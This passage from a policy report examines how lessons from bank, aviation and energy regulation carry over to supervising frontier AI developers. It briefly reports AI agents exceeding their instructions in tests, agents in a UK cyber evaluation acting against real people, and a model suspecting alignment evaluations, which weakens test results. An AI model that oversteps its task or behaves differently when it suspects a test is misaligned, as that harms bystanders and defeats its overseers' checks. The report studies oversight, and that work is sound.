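| US financial rules | Power over swaps; checks on many mortgage companies | 2008 crisis | 6 for half the required rules | Rules ordered by Congress; a consumer bureau with its own income | Exemptions in 2018–19, bureau cuts from 2025 |
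| US bank supervision | Willingness to challenge banks | 2008 crisis | Under 1 for the first stress test, 2 for central coordination | Stress tests and dedicated teams | Higher size thresholds from 2018, staff cuts from 2025 |

Governments usually restored regulators' legal power and funding before their expertise. The fastest recoveries relied on people already trained elsewhere, such as the examiners sent to Dallas in 1986 or the staff the consumer bureau took from other agencies. The FAA in the 1980s and the drilling regulator after 2010 had to train recruits, and both were still struggling to do so years later. Electricity regulation recovered quickly because the industry had already written most of the standards.

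Disasters did not prompt every repair. The transportation secretary reversed the FAA's staff cuts in early 1984, twelve years before the ValuJet crash. Adding staff was not always the answer either, because the FAA's inspector at Southwest and the Fed's team at Silicon Valley Bank both knew about serious problems.

Governments mostly weakened the new arrangements without repealing them, by raising thresholds, granting exemptions or letting staff leave, often within ten years of the disaster. The winter standard for power plants instead became stricter with each version. Acts of Parliament or Congress generally lasted longer than ministers' orders, as Britain's split regulator and the yearly bank examinations show. The consumer bureau is the main exception, because Congress gave it an income but did not require a minimum amount of work.

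### What disaster cases leave out

Nearly every case in the table became well known because something went badly wrong. Commissions rarely write reports about regulators that rebuilt their staff in time or never lost them.

Suppose 100 regulators each lose a fifth of their staff and 10 of them then suffer a disaster. Someone who studies only those 10 will find staff cuts in every case and miss the 90 regulators that had the same cuts but no disaster. If 8 in 100 fully staffed regulators also suffer disasters, the cuts raised the risk only from 8% to 10%.

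The thrift crisis includes a lesser-known success, the mutual savings banks that the FDIC could afford to close in time. The studies of the Dallas district and of banks in different Federal Reserve districts partly avoid the problem of looking only at failures, because they include institutions that did not fail. The other cases are good evidence of how a regulator can fail and how long repairs take, but they provide little evidence about how often a loss of staff ends in disaster or about undramatic remedies such as a steady training budget.

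### How AI developers differ

Few companies develop frontier AI. Six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, and one of those, Nvidia, mainly makes chips. By comparison, about 4,000 thrifts had federal insurance in 1980. A few hundred officials could know every American developer well, as the Fed's teams know the eight largest banks. But a regulator that falls out with one developer loses the cooperation of a large part of the industry, and researchers have too few firms to compare. The nearest precedent is Boeing, whose size made every FAA penalty a problem for airlines too.

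Pay is a bigger obstacle for frontier AI than in the earlier cases. Even if the government added the 25% premium that Congress allowed for offshore engineers to the normal federal maximum of about $195,000, a senior AI researcher would earn far less than at a developer.

Regulators also have no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is. Bank examiners can start from a capital ratio, which misled regulators at IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank but gave Congress something to attach automatic penalties to. Even evaluators with unusual access to an AI developer have trouble interpreting what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers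 were very uncertain about it too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

An AI model can be dangerous before its release. A badly designed airliner threatens passengers only once airlines fly it, so the FAA can wait for the finished design and still prevent a crash. An AI developer may use a new model internally for months, giving it access to computers and code, and someone could steal it during that time. A regulator that only approved releases would not oversee this internal use. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for independent checks before internal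 use as well as before release.

Software also crosses borders more easily than a bank or a drilling rig. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models in June, the company had to switch them off for Americans too. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them and no government can recall them. International cooperation has worked in aviation, where most countries accept a competent regulator's certificates after their own review, but that trust took decades to build.

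Finally, AI has no earlier regulator to restore. The Bank Board could borrow examiners from eleven other districts, and NERC inherited four decades of industry practice. The US AI testing center has about $10 million a year and no legal power. The closest earlier cases are the CFTC, which took responsibility for swaps in 2010, and the consumer bureau, which took responsibility for mortgage companies. Both succeeded, but the CFTC had regulated a similar market for decades, and the bureau could hire experienced examiners.

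### How much can change while a rule is pending

AI also changes quickly, and METR publishes the best-known measure of its pace. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains the method in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A five-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for five hours, and the model will still fail at many five-hour tasks.

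In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon would double five times during an 18-month delay, becoming 32 times as long.

The table repeats the calculation with two slower rates from METR (2026), which updated its estimates in January.

| Delay | Doubling every 196 days (trend from 2019) | Doubling every 131 days (trend from 2023) | Doubling every 3.6 months (November 2026) |
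|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 7.5 | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| 18 months | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 180 days | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Regulators needed four years to finish 52% of the rules that Dodd-Frank required, by Davis Polk's count. Congress gave a council of regulators about 180 days just to study the Volcker Rule. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), most of the SAFE AI Act, a bill drafted in late 2026, would take 18 months to come into effect. The paper calls this the bill's biggest problem, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

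These figures illustrate the problem but do not predict what AI will be able to do. The best public models in November could handle tasks that take a person up to about 27 hours. Thirteen doublings would bring that to more than 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work. Nobody could time people on such tasks, and many things could slow the trend before then.

The measure is also uncertain. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Changing the set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Cotra noted that the estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling times are more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis,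 allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Doublings of AI time horizons don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

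Most of the tasks also have answers a computer can check, which makes them easier to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on other tasks. METR has begun to test work that requires judgment, including designing evaluations. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models as borderline above its standard on this task, and models from a year earlier as clearly below it.

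Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the length OpenAI had measured and 41 times the length Google had measured. This is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizon as the length of job an employee could hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence about the pace of change, because employees' requests differ from METR's tasks in more than length.

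Some rules would go out of date faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents works the same way whether a model can handle a one-hour task or a one-month task, but a rule that names a particular test could become useless within a year, once every new model passes or fails it. Even at the slowest rate in the table, horizons would double seven times in four years, so detailed technical rules written at the pace of Dodd-Frank would describe models that developers had long since replaced.

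### Courts no longer defer to agencies

Regulators often deal with new products by applying old statutes to them. Until 2024, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron*, gave US agencies some room to do this. If a statute was unclear, a court had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was permissible, even if the judges preferred another.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case brought by fishing companies against a rule making them pay for observers on their boats. The court held, by six votes to three, that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its powers (ELR, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 2024). The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which states that "the reviewing court shall decide all relevant questions of law" (The Regulatory Review, *The End of the Chevron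 Era*).

Suppose Congress tells a new agency to test "frontier models" before release but doesn't define the term. A developer then adapts an old model to make it much more capable, and the agency orders a test. Before 2024, the agency would probably have won if its reading was reasonable. Now the developer wins if the judge thinks the better reading covers only newly trained models.

Congress can avoid much of this by expressly letting the agency define the term, because courts still respect discretion that a statute clearly grants. The ruling also constrains officials who want to relax a rule, since they can't count on deference for a narrower reading. The ruling matters less for supervision, which depends more on access and persuasion than on how disputed words are read. But in a field where new technology can make a statute's terms outdated within a couple of years, careful drafting matters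 more than it did in 1991 or 2010.

### The president can dismiss most agency heads

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court gave the president more control over regulators. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court ruled for the president six to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld such limits on dismissal.

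The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. The dissenters argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the court treats writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power. Any agency that regulated AI developers would need at least some of these powers.

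In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' protection from removal and citing the institution's distinct history. A new AI agency could hardly claim a similar history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes the decision as narrow, resting on the administration's failure to let the governor argue her case.

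Congress can still require Senate confirmation of an agency's leaders and set procedures the agency must follow. If a commission runs the agency, Congress can also require a quorum or votes from both parties before the commission acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow or stop an agency's work. Either would be a serious problem in an industry where developers release new models every few months.

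The ruling makes less difference to the three main AI bills in Congress. Each would put its regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary a president could already dismiss at will. But Congress probably can no longer create the kind of agency that Graham and Reilly wanted after Deepwater Horizon, led by a director whose fixed term would outlast a presidency.

The court did not settle how far the president's power to dismiss officials extends below the top. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling raises questions about lower-ranking officers and civil service protections. An AI regulator would depend heavily on specialists willing to report unwelcome test results, and a president who could dismiss them directly would have much more influence over what they reported.

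## Staff, funding, company access and tests: do they carry over to AI?

An AI regulator would need specialists before presidential pressure on them became a concern. In the earlier cases, regulators added staff fastest by borrowing trained people, as the thrift regulator did for its Dallas district in 1986.

### Hiring and borrowing specialists

No other US regulator has a reserve of people who can test frontier AI. Most people with this skill work for the developers, and fewer work at nonprofits such as METR, at the NSA and national laboratories, and at the UK's AISI. An American agency would have to outbid these employers, borrow their staff or train its own.

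In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that addressed staff and funding. The Great American AI Act would write the Commerce Department's testing center into law. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The center could also hire critical technical experts at salaries above the normal federal scale. The Labor Department could appoint up to 20 AI experts, but only at the scale's top grade.

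If the center spent $1 million a year on each of 40 senior researchers, including benefits and overhead, that would take $40 million. The other $60 million would pay for about 170 people at the $350,000 each that the Institute for Progress assumed, with nothing left for computing. The center could afford a small group of highly paid experts, but not a whole staff of them. A small group can still do a lot, especially in designing tests and writing rules.

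Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, concedes that governments often refuse to match industry salaries, but argues that they can still attract people by offering public service and the authority to make real decisions. That is plausible, but the center has no such authority today, and Collin Burns's four days as its director may have discouraged other candidates.

Borrowing engineers from developers would bring in knowledge quickly, but some of them would be judging companies they hoped to return to. The Great American AI Act would limit their role by requiring each temporary fellow, contractor or consultant, along with the head of the agency, to certify that the temporary worker would not perform "inherently governmental functions," meaning work that only officials may do. An engineer on loan could help design a test, for example, but could not decide whether to punish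 a company that failed it. The rule is sensible, but it means that borrowed engineers could not replace permanent officials as the visiting examiners did in Dallas.

Training recruits takes time that an AI regulator may not have. Someone who spends a year learning to run a particular test may find that every new model passes it. Skills such as questioning engineers or noticing that a company's evidence doesn't support its conclusion last longer. The FAA's experience suggests hiring experienced people before recruits, because the agency's bulk hiring in the 1980s left too few inspectors free to teach.

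Support for a larger expert staff extends beyond people who want more regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw possible benefits in building up the center in its current role, as a basis for voluntary cooperation with companies. But in July, Trahan and Obernolte left the center out of their next version of the bill, the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique of the bill, explains that the center's duties broadly went to a new under secretary of commerce, whom the secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Congress has not passed any version.

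### Charging developers

Levies on firms protected earlier regulators only when the regulators controlled their own spending and the firms could not leave. The Bank Board collected levies, but others controlled its spending. Thrifts could escape the Office of Thrift Supervision's levies by changing their charters. AI developers could not escape this way if Congress made a single federal agency responsible for regulating them and charged every company that sold its models in the United States.

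The Great American AI Act would have let the center collect fees from developers with more than $500 million in revenue and from the private auditors it licensed. Dividing the fees would be awkward because so few companies would pay them. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would owe $20 million. That is 4% of revenue for a company that has just crossed the threshold, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion.

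Charging in proportion to revenue would be fairer. But if one developer earned $50 billion and four others earned $1 billion each, the largest would pay more than 90% of the regulator's fees. If the fee were compulsory, that developer couldn't withdraw the money, but it could still lobby Congress about the rate.

Congress could instead charge for computing, for example with a fee for every training run above a threshold. A newcomer with large investors and no sales would then pay its share while it was building the model. But the regulator would have to check the companies' own figures, and a developer that found a more efficient training method would pay less even if its model were no safer. Trahan's summary describes fees on companies and does not mention a charge on computing.

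Congress could still cut the center's money under any of these plans. An authorization such as the $100 million only permits spending, and the appropriations committees decide each year how much to provide. Funding the center through fees would not necessarily prevent cuts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, yet Congress still sets that budget every year. Unless the law let the center spend its fees without annual approval, Congress could give it less than developers paid.

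Even the consumer bureau, which had that freedom, lost funding when Congress lowered its cap and its own leaders stopped asking for money. Under the Great American AI Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the center's director and could choose someone equally unwilling to spend. A levy would therefore protect the center well if Congress neglected to fund it, but only weakly if the administration were hostile to it.

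### Supervision inside the companies

Besides staff and money, officials overseeing a company need to be able to see what is happening inside it and be willing to act on what they see. The FAA failed to see what was happening inside Boeing, and its inspector at Southwest Airlines was unwilling to act on what was happening there.

Wills proposes giving AI supervisors broad rights to information and discretion over how to respond. Congress would ban some activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The developer would report regularly on its work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then request documents about anything that worried them and sit in on internal meetings.

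At first they would mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. They would also learn about models that a company was using only internally.

In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that this much discretion is justified only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much freedom, and supervision has a realistic chance of working. Frontier AI meets the first condition fairly well, because rules written as slowly as Dodd-Frank's would describe outdated models.

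Whether the second condition is met depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Wills calls many of the most serious risks speculative and treats this as a reason to start with supervision, which lets officials gather information now and hold back on strict rules. AI agents have since acted outside their instructions in several tests, which makes loss of control less speculative. The third condition is the hardest to meet because it requires staff and money that the government does not yet have.

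Some supporters want continuous supervision, with a dedicated team for each developer. The Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banks in 2014. The NRC goes further and has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s.

Dedicated teams suit AI because a model can become dangerous between scheduled inspections, especially if its developer is already using it internally. Standard reports are also easier to game than questions from someone who has followed the company for years. The cost is manageable because there are so few companies. Teams of 15 to 20 at five developers would need 75 to 100 people, or $26 million to $35 million a year at $350,000 per person.

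Resident inspectors make the most sense where officials have to look at physical equipment, such as pumps and valves. An AI developer's important records are digital, so inspectors could do much of their work remotely. They would need to visit to work on a model's weights, which should not leave the company's computers.

Stationing inspectors on site does not guarantee that they will catch serious problems either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, although NRC inspectors had worked at the plant throughout.

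Bank and nuclear supervisors also have agreed measures, such as capital ratios and the estimated chance of damage to a reactor core. Supporters of AI supervision argue that the lack of such measures for AI favors flexible oversight over fixed rules. It does weaken the case for fixed rules, but supervisors still have to convince their own superiors. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank had detailed financial figures and still spent months gathering evidence. AI supervisors who could say only that a model's behavior seems worrying would have a harder time.

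### Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, which Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy are drafting, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bill's testing center could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of its AI research. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and due process, and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

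Testing AI models before internal use would cover a period that release approvals miss, but supervision covers more than testing. The most important warning about the 737 MAX, a test pilot's slow reaction in a simulator, was in Boeing's files, and no test of the finished aircraft would have revealed it. Evaluators at an AI developer would also need the right to read internal documents and question employees.

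A new agency would need much of the bill's 18-month delay to hire staff anyway, so the delay would do less harm if Congress funded the agency on the first day.

### Capture, secrecy and arbitrary power

Wills lists several drawbacks of supervision, including that supervisors may become too deferential to the companies they watch, especially when those companies can offer them much higher salaries. New York Fed employees said this happened within weeks at banks.

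To keep supervisors from growing too close to the companies they oversee, regulators in banking and nuclear power can move them between companies at least every five years, make them wait before joining a company they oversaw, and examine the same issue at several companies at once.

Comparisons across companies should carry over well to AI, because a handful of specialists could study how every major developer guards its model weights. Rotating staff between companies is harder with a small team, since the agency loses knowledge of a company with each move. A long waiting period before staff can join a developer could also discourage recruits, because developers are the main alternative employers for people with these skills. A shorter wait that covered only the company a person had supervised might work better.

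Another objection is that companies share sensitive material more readily if officials keep it confidential, but outsiders then cannot tell whether the officials are being too lenient. Regulators could publish their conclusions without the details, as the Federal Reserve does with each bank's stress-test results. Access to sensitive material also makes supervisors a target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges, though keeping model weights on company premises would reduce that danger.

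Excessive secrecy is already a problem, even without formal supervision. Just Security points out that the NSA uses a secret procedure to decide which models fall under the June executive order. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models, so outsiders did not know which ones it covered.

The most serious objection is that supervisors who can delay a product on their own judgment would have arbitrary power. They could favor one company over another, and companies may not know how to comply. Wills accepts that this creates tension with the rule of law.

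AI developers already face arbitrary power. LawAI, a legal research group, criticized the June export controls on Anthropic partly because the government had given the company no due process. In August five Democratic senators complained to the administration about what the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called its "unpredictable oversight" and "opaque standards." A statute that required written reasons and let companies appeal would leave officials less room for favoritism than they have now.

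That reply is persuasive about the present but less reassuring about the future, because Wills assumes that expert public servants would exercise the discretion. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of most agencies, so political appointees could use a supervisor's broad powers to reward or punish a developer. Congress can reduce this risk by defining the grounds for blocking a model, but narrower grounds also leave supervisors less able to respond to unforeseen dangers.

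### Model tests and bank stress tests

In a model evaluation, testers give an AI system tasks and record what it does. For example, they might ask it to break into a computer network they have built and count how often it succeeds. Like stress tests, model evaluations use an artificial situation to reveal a danger before it causes harm.

The Federal Reserve's stress tests worked because they had a clear measure, the capital ratio, and a clear consequence, a limit on dividends. A bank that fell short also had a ready remedy, raising more capital.

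Nobody can yet convert a model's test scores into a comparable measure of safety. Suppose a model breaks into 6 of 10 test networks. Officials would still have to judge whether its guardrails would stop criminals from using it this way, and how much it would add to the tools criminals already have. Remedies are also less certain, because a developer can retrain a model or add guardrails and still not know whether the danger is gone.

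Tests are also better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a network, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a *Washington Examiner* op-ed in favor of the Obernolte-Trahan bill, concedes that researchers "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe."

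A legal pass mark would also be hard to define. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still has no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. Terms such as "severe risk" could be similarly hard to define.

Khan also points out that an agency has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, including public comment, when it changes binding requirements. Banks used a similar argument to press the Fed to release its stress-test models. AI developers could make the same demand, but publishing test questions would let them train their models on the answers. Congress might therefore have to let the regulator keep the questions secret and publish only what it measures and the pass mark.

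### When models suspect a test

A further problem with AI evaluations is that the model may recognize them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule unobserved.

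The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test improved the model's behavior, but testers can no longer assume that it didn't. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in real use. A bad result still counts, since a model that breaks rules while it suspects a test has clearly failed.

Volkswagen created this problem deliberately by programming diesel cars to cut their emissions when their software detected a laboratory test. Researchers uncovered the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model can pick up on signs of a test without anyone programming it to, but regulators similarly need evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests.

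Companies already collect some of this evidence by having one AI system review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. Officials inside a company could examine these records to see how the AI behaved outside staged tests. This is a strong argument for giving AI regulators access to the companies, rather than relying on tests at the time of release. However, UK AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

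Tests are still useful for finding specific dangers and comparing developers. A regulator can rely on a test that shows a model helping someone build a weapon, but it should be much more cautious about concluding that a model is safe because a test found no danger.

### Approval before release

The Trump administration already approves some releases informally. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave the government their names. According to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. But compliance with the underlying order is voluntary and, as Just Security argues, a voluntary system cannot bind an unwilling developer.

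Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval for advanced models. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. His bill relies on private verification organizations to do the testing that government evaluators would do under the SAFE AI Act. In *Check Before Launch*, Third Way, a center-left think tank, describes the government's testing center as an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release.

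A power to withhold approval, like the FDA's over new drugs, is useful only if the agency can finish its reviews. In June OpenAI proposed compulsory testing by the center before release, but the center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center missed a deadline. Khan concludes that such a requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to the center's capacity. Also in June, Anthropic proposed a stricter system in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed testing.

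Suppose five developers each submit four models a year and the agency can test one a month, or 12 of the 20. If a missed deadline means automatic release, the other eight reach the public without a full test, and Congress can weaken pre-release testing by cutting the agency's budget. If models must wait until the agency finishes, eight are in the queue at the end of the first year, and the last of them waits about eight months. Developers would then press officials to hurry, which might weaken the reviews.

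Even a well-funded tester can be unable to run some of its tests. In August UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most evaluations around the end of September, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If Britain had used an OpenAI-style gate with a 30-day deadline, a developer could have released a model during the pause without the most important cyber tests.

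If AI models have to wait for approval, companies have a reason to want the regulator well staffed. Drug makers accepted fees in 1992 partly because slow FDA reviews were delaying their products. But these fees tend to pay for faster approvals, and approvals can crowd out other work. An AI agency with one group of specialists would have to choose between approvals and inspections, as FAA offices did in the 1980s when they put new airlines' applications first.

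Khan warns that if Congress displaces state laws before a federal testing system works, neither will be in effect. The Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years after it became law, and the center would have spent much of that time recruiting people to run the tests. The three main bills now before Congress leave stronger state laws in place.

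## Private bodies, deadlines and automatic triggers: do they carry over to AI?

Unlike the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave private firms to test AI models. These firms can pay market salaries, which would ease the hiring problem. But members of Boeing's approval unit, whom Boeing paid, did not pass warnings about the 737 MAX to the FAA. A private AI auditor could face the same conflict of interest if the developer it checks pays it.

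### Licensed auditors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create government licenses for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private auditors of AI developers. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill in July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision still uses IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it leaves stronger state laws alone. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision.

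The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan. It would also hire an outside auditor each year to check that it was following the plan. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need an IVO as well, to judge whether the plan was good enough. The IVO's work would go as follows:

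- The developer gives the IVO access to its staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models it uses only internally.
- At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, listing weaknesses and recommending repairs.
- The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
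- If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding.

Simultaneous reporting improves on the arrangement at Boeing, where unit members had to raise a concern with colleagues before going to the FAA. A developer could still argue with its IVO during drafting, but it could not keep the finished report from the government.

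### Who pays the auditor

The developer would choose and pay its IVO. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits on similar terms, and Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects it to produce a race to the bottom, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. Bullock thinks federal licensing rules could prevent this, because a federal agency can define an adequate audit and revoke the licenses of firms that fall short.

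Under the July text, a new under secretary of commerce could license an applicant only after finding that it had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry. IVOs would report their funding sources, and the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if a change compromised its independence. GAO would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent in practice.

These checks are stricter than the FAA's were before 2020, when Boeing chose the members of its unit. But a firm with no shares in AI companies and no former AI executives can still need the next contract. If there were five developers and five IVOs with one customer each, an IVO that lost its customer would lose all its income. The July text leaves it to the regulations whether a developer may switch from a strict IVO to a more lenient one.

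There is good evidence that the way auditors get their work affects how truthfully they report. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of random assignment.

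Congress could copy this for AI by having the government assign IVOs to developers and pay them from a levy. The IVOs would then be close to government contractors, and one alternative is for the government to do the work itself. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a market of private assessors built from nothing. The best argument for using IVOs instead is that contractors can offer salaries that the civil service cannot.

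### What happens after a bad report

Bullock pointed out that under the earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, a developer might not have to do anything meaningful about an auditor's findings. The July text closes only part of this gap. A developer would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its report, but the text sets no penalty for responding that it will make no changes. The under secretary's regulations must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action," and they might add such a penalty. But courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Bullock would prefer Congress to write the duty to act on findings into the law itself.

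The emergency order covers only the worst cases. If a problem is more than a routine weakness but not an imminent catastrophe, an IVO could write one critical report after another without any official having to act. GAO found much the same at thrifts in the 1980s, where examiners documented serious problems for years.

The July text would also protect IVOs from most lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This would help small firms enter the business, because one lawsuit could otherwise bankrupt them. But the threat of lawsuits helps keep other auditors careful, and IVOs would mostly not face it. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, praising the bill for creating verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." Under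 the July text, that accountability would come mainly from the threat of losing a license.

Auditors also need records to check. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) considers the July bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The MAX case supports the point about records, since Boeing did not update some of its safety documents when it extended MCAS.

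The companies that signed the September accord with the White House have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The companies also have until January 31 to put minimum internal standards in place, so the auditors may start work before there are any standards to check.

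### Hadfield's market in regulation

Supporters of private verification have a more ambitious argument than the one about salaries. In 2019 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set a target for outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to meet it. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the license of any that missed the target.

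Hadfield argues that legislatures and agencies cannot write technical rules as fast as AI changes, while private regulators could attract investment and engineers. The government would need only enough expertise to measure results, which is a smaller job than designing the methods. The July text uses part of this idea. Each IVO would propose its own tests and explain how it would keep them up to date, and it would lose its license if new technology made its methods obsolete. This should stay current longer than a list of tests in a regulation.

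The proposal depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. It could work for harms that happen often enough to count, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. But catastrophes are so rare that if an IVO's clients go five years without one, the government can't tell whether the IVO is good or lucky. The July text instead requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could disagree completely about whether a given model meets that standard.

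Competition also works better when there are many buyers. A private regulator that serves hundreds of firms can lose a few by being strict and still stay in business, but an IVO with one or two clients cannot. If officials revoked an IVO's license, a developer might also be left with nobody qualified to audit it.

### A self-regulatory organization for AI

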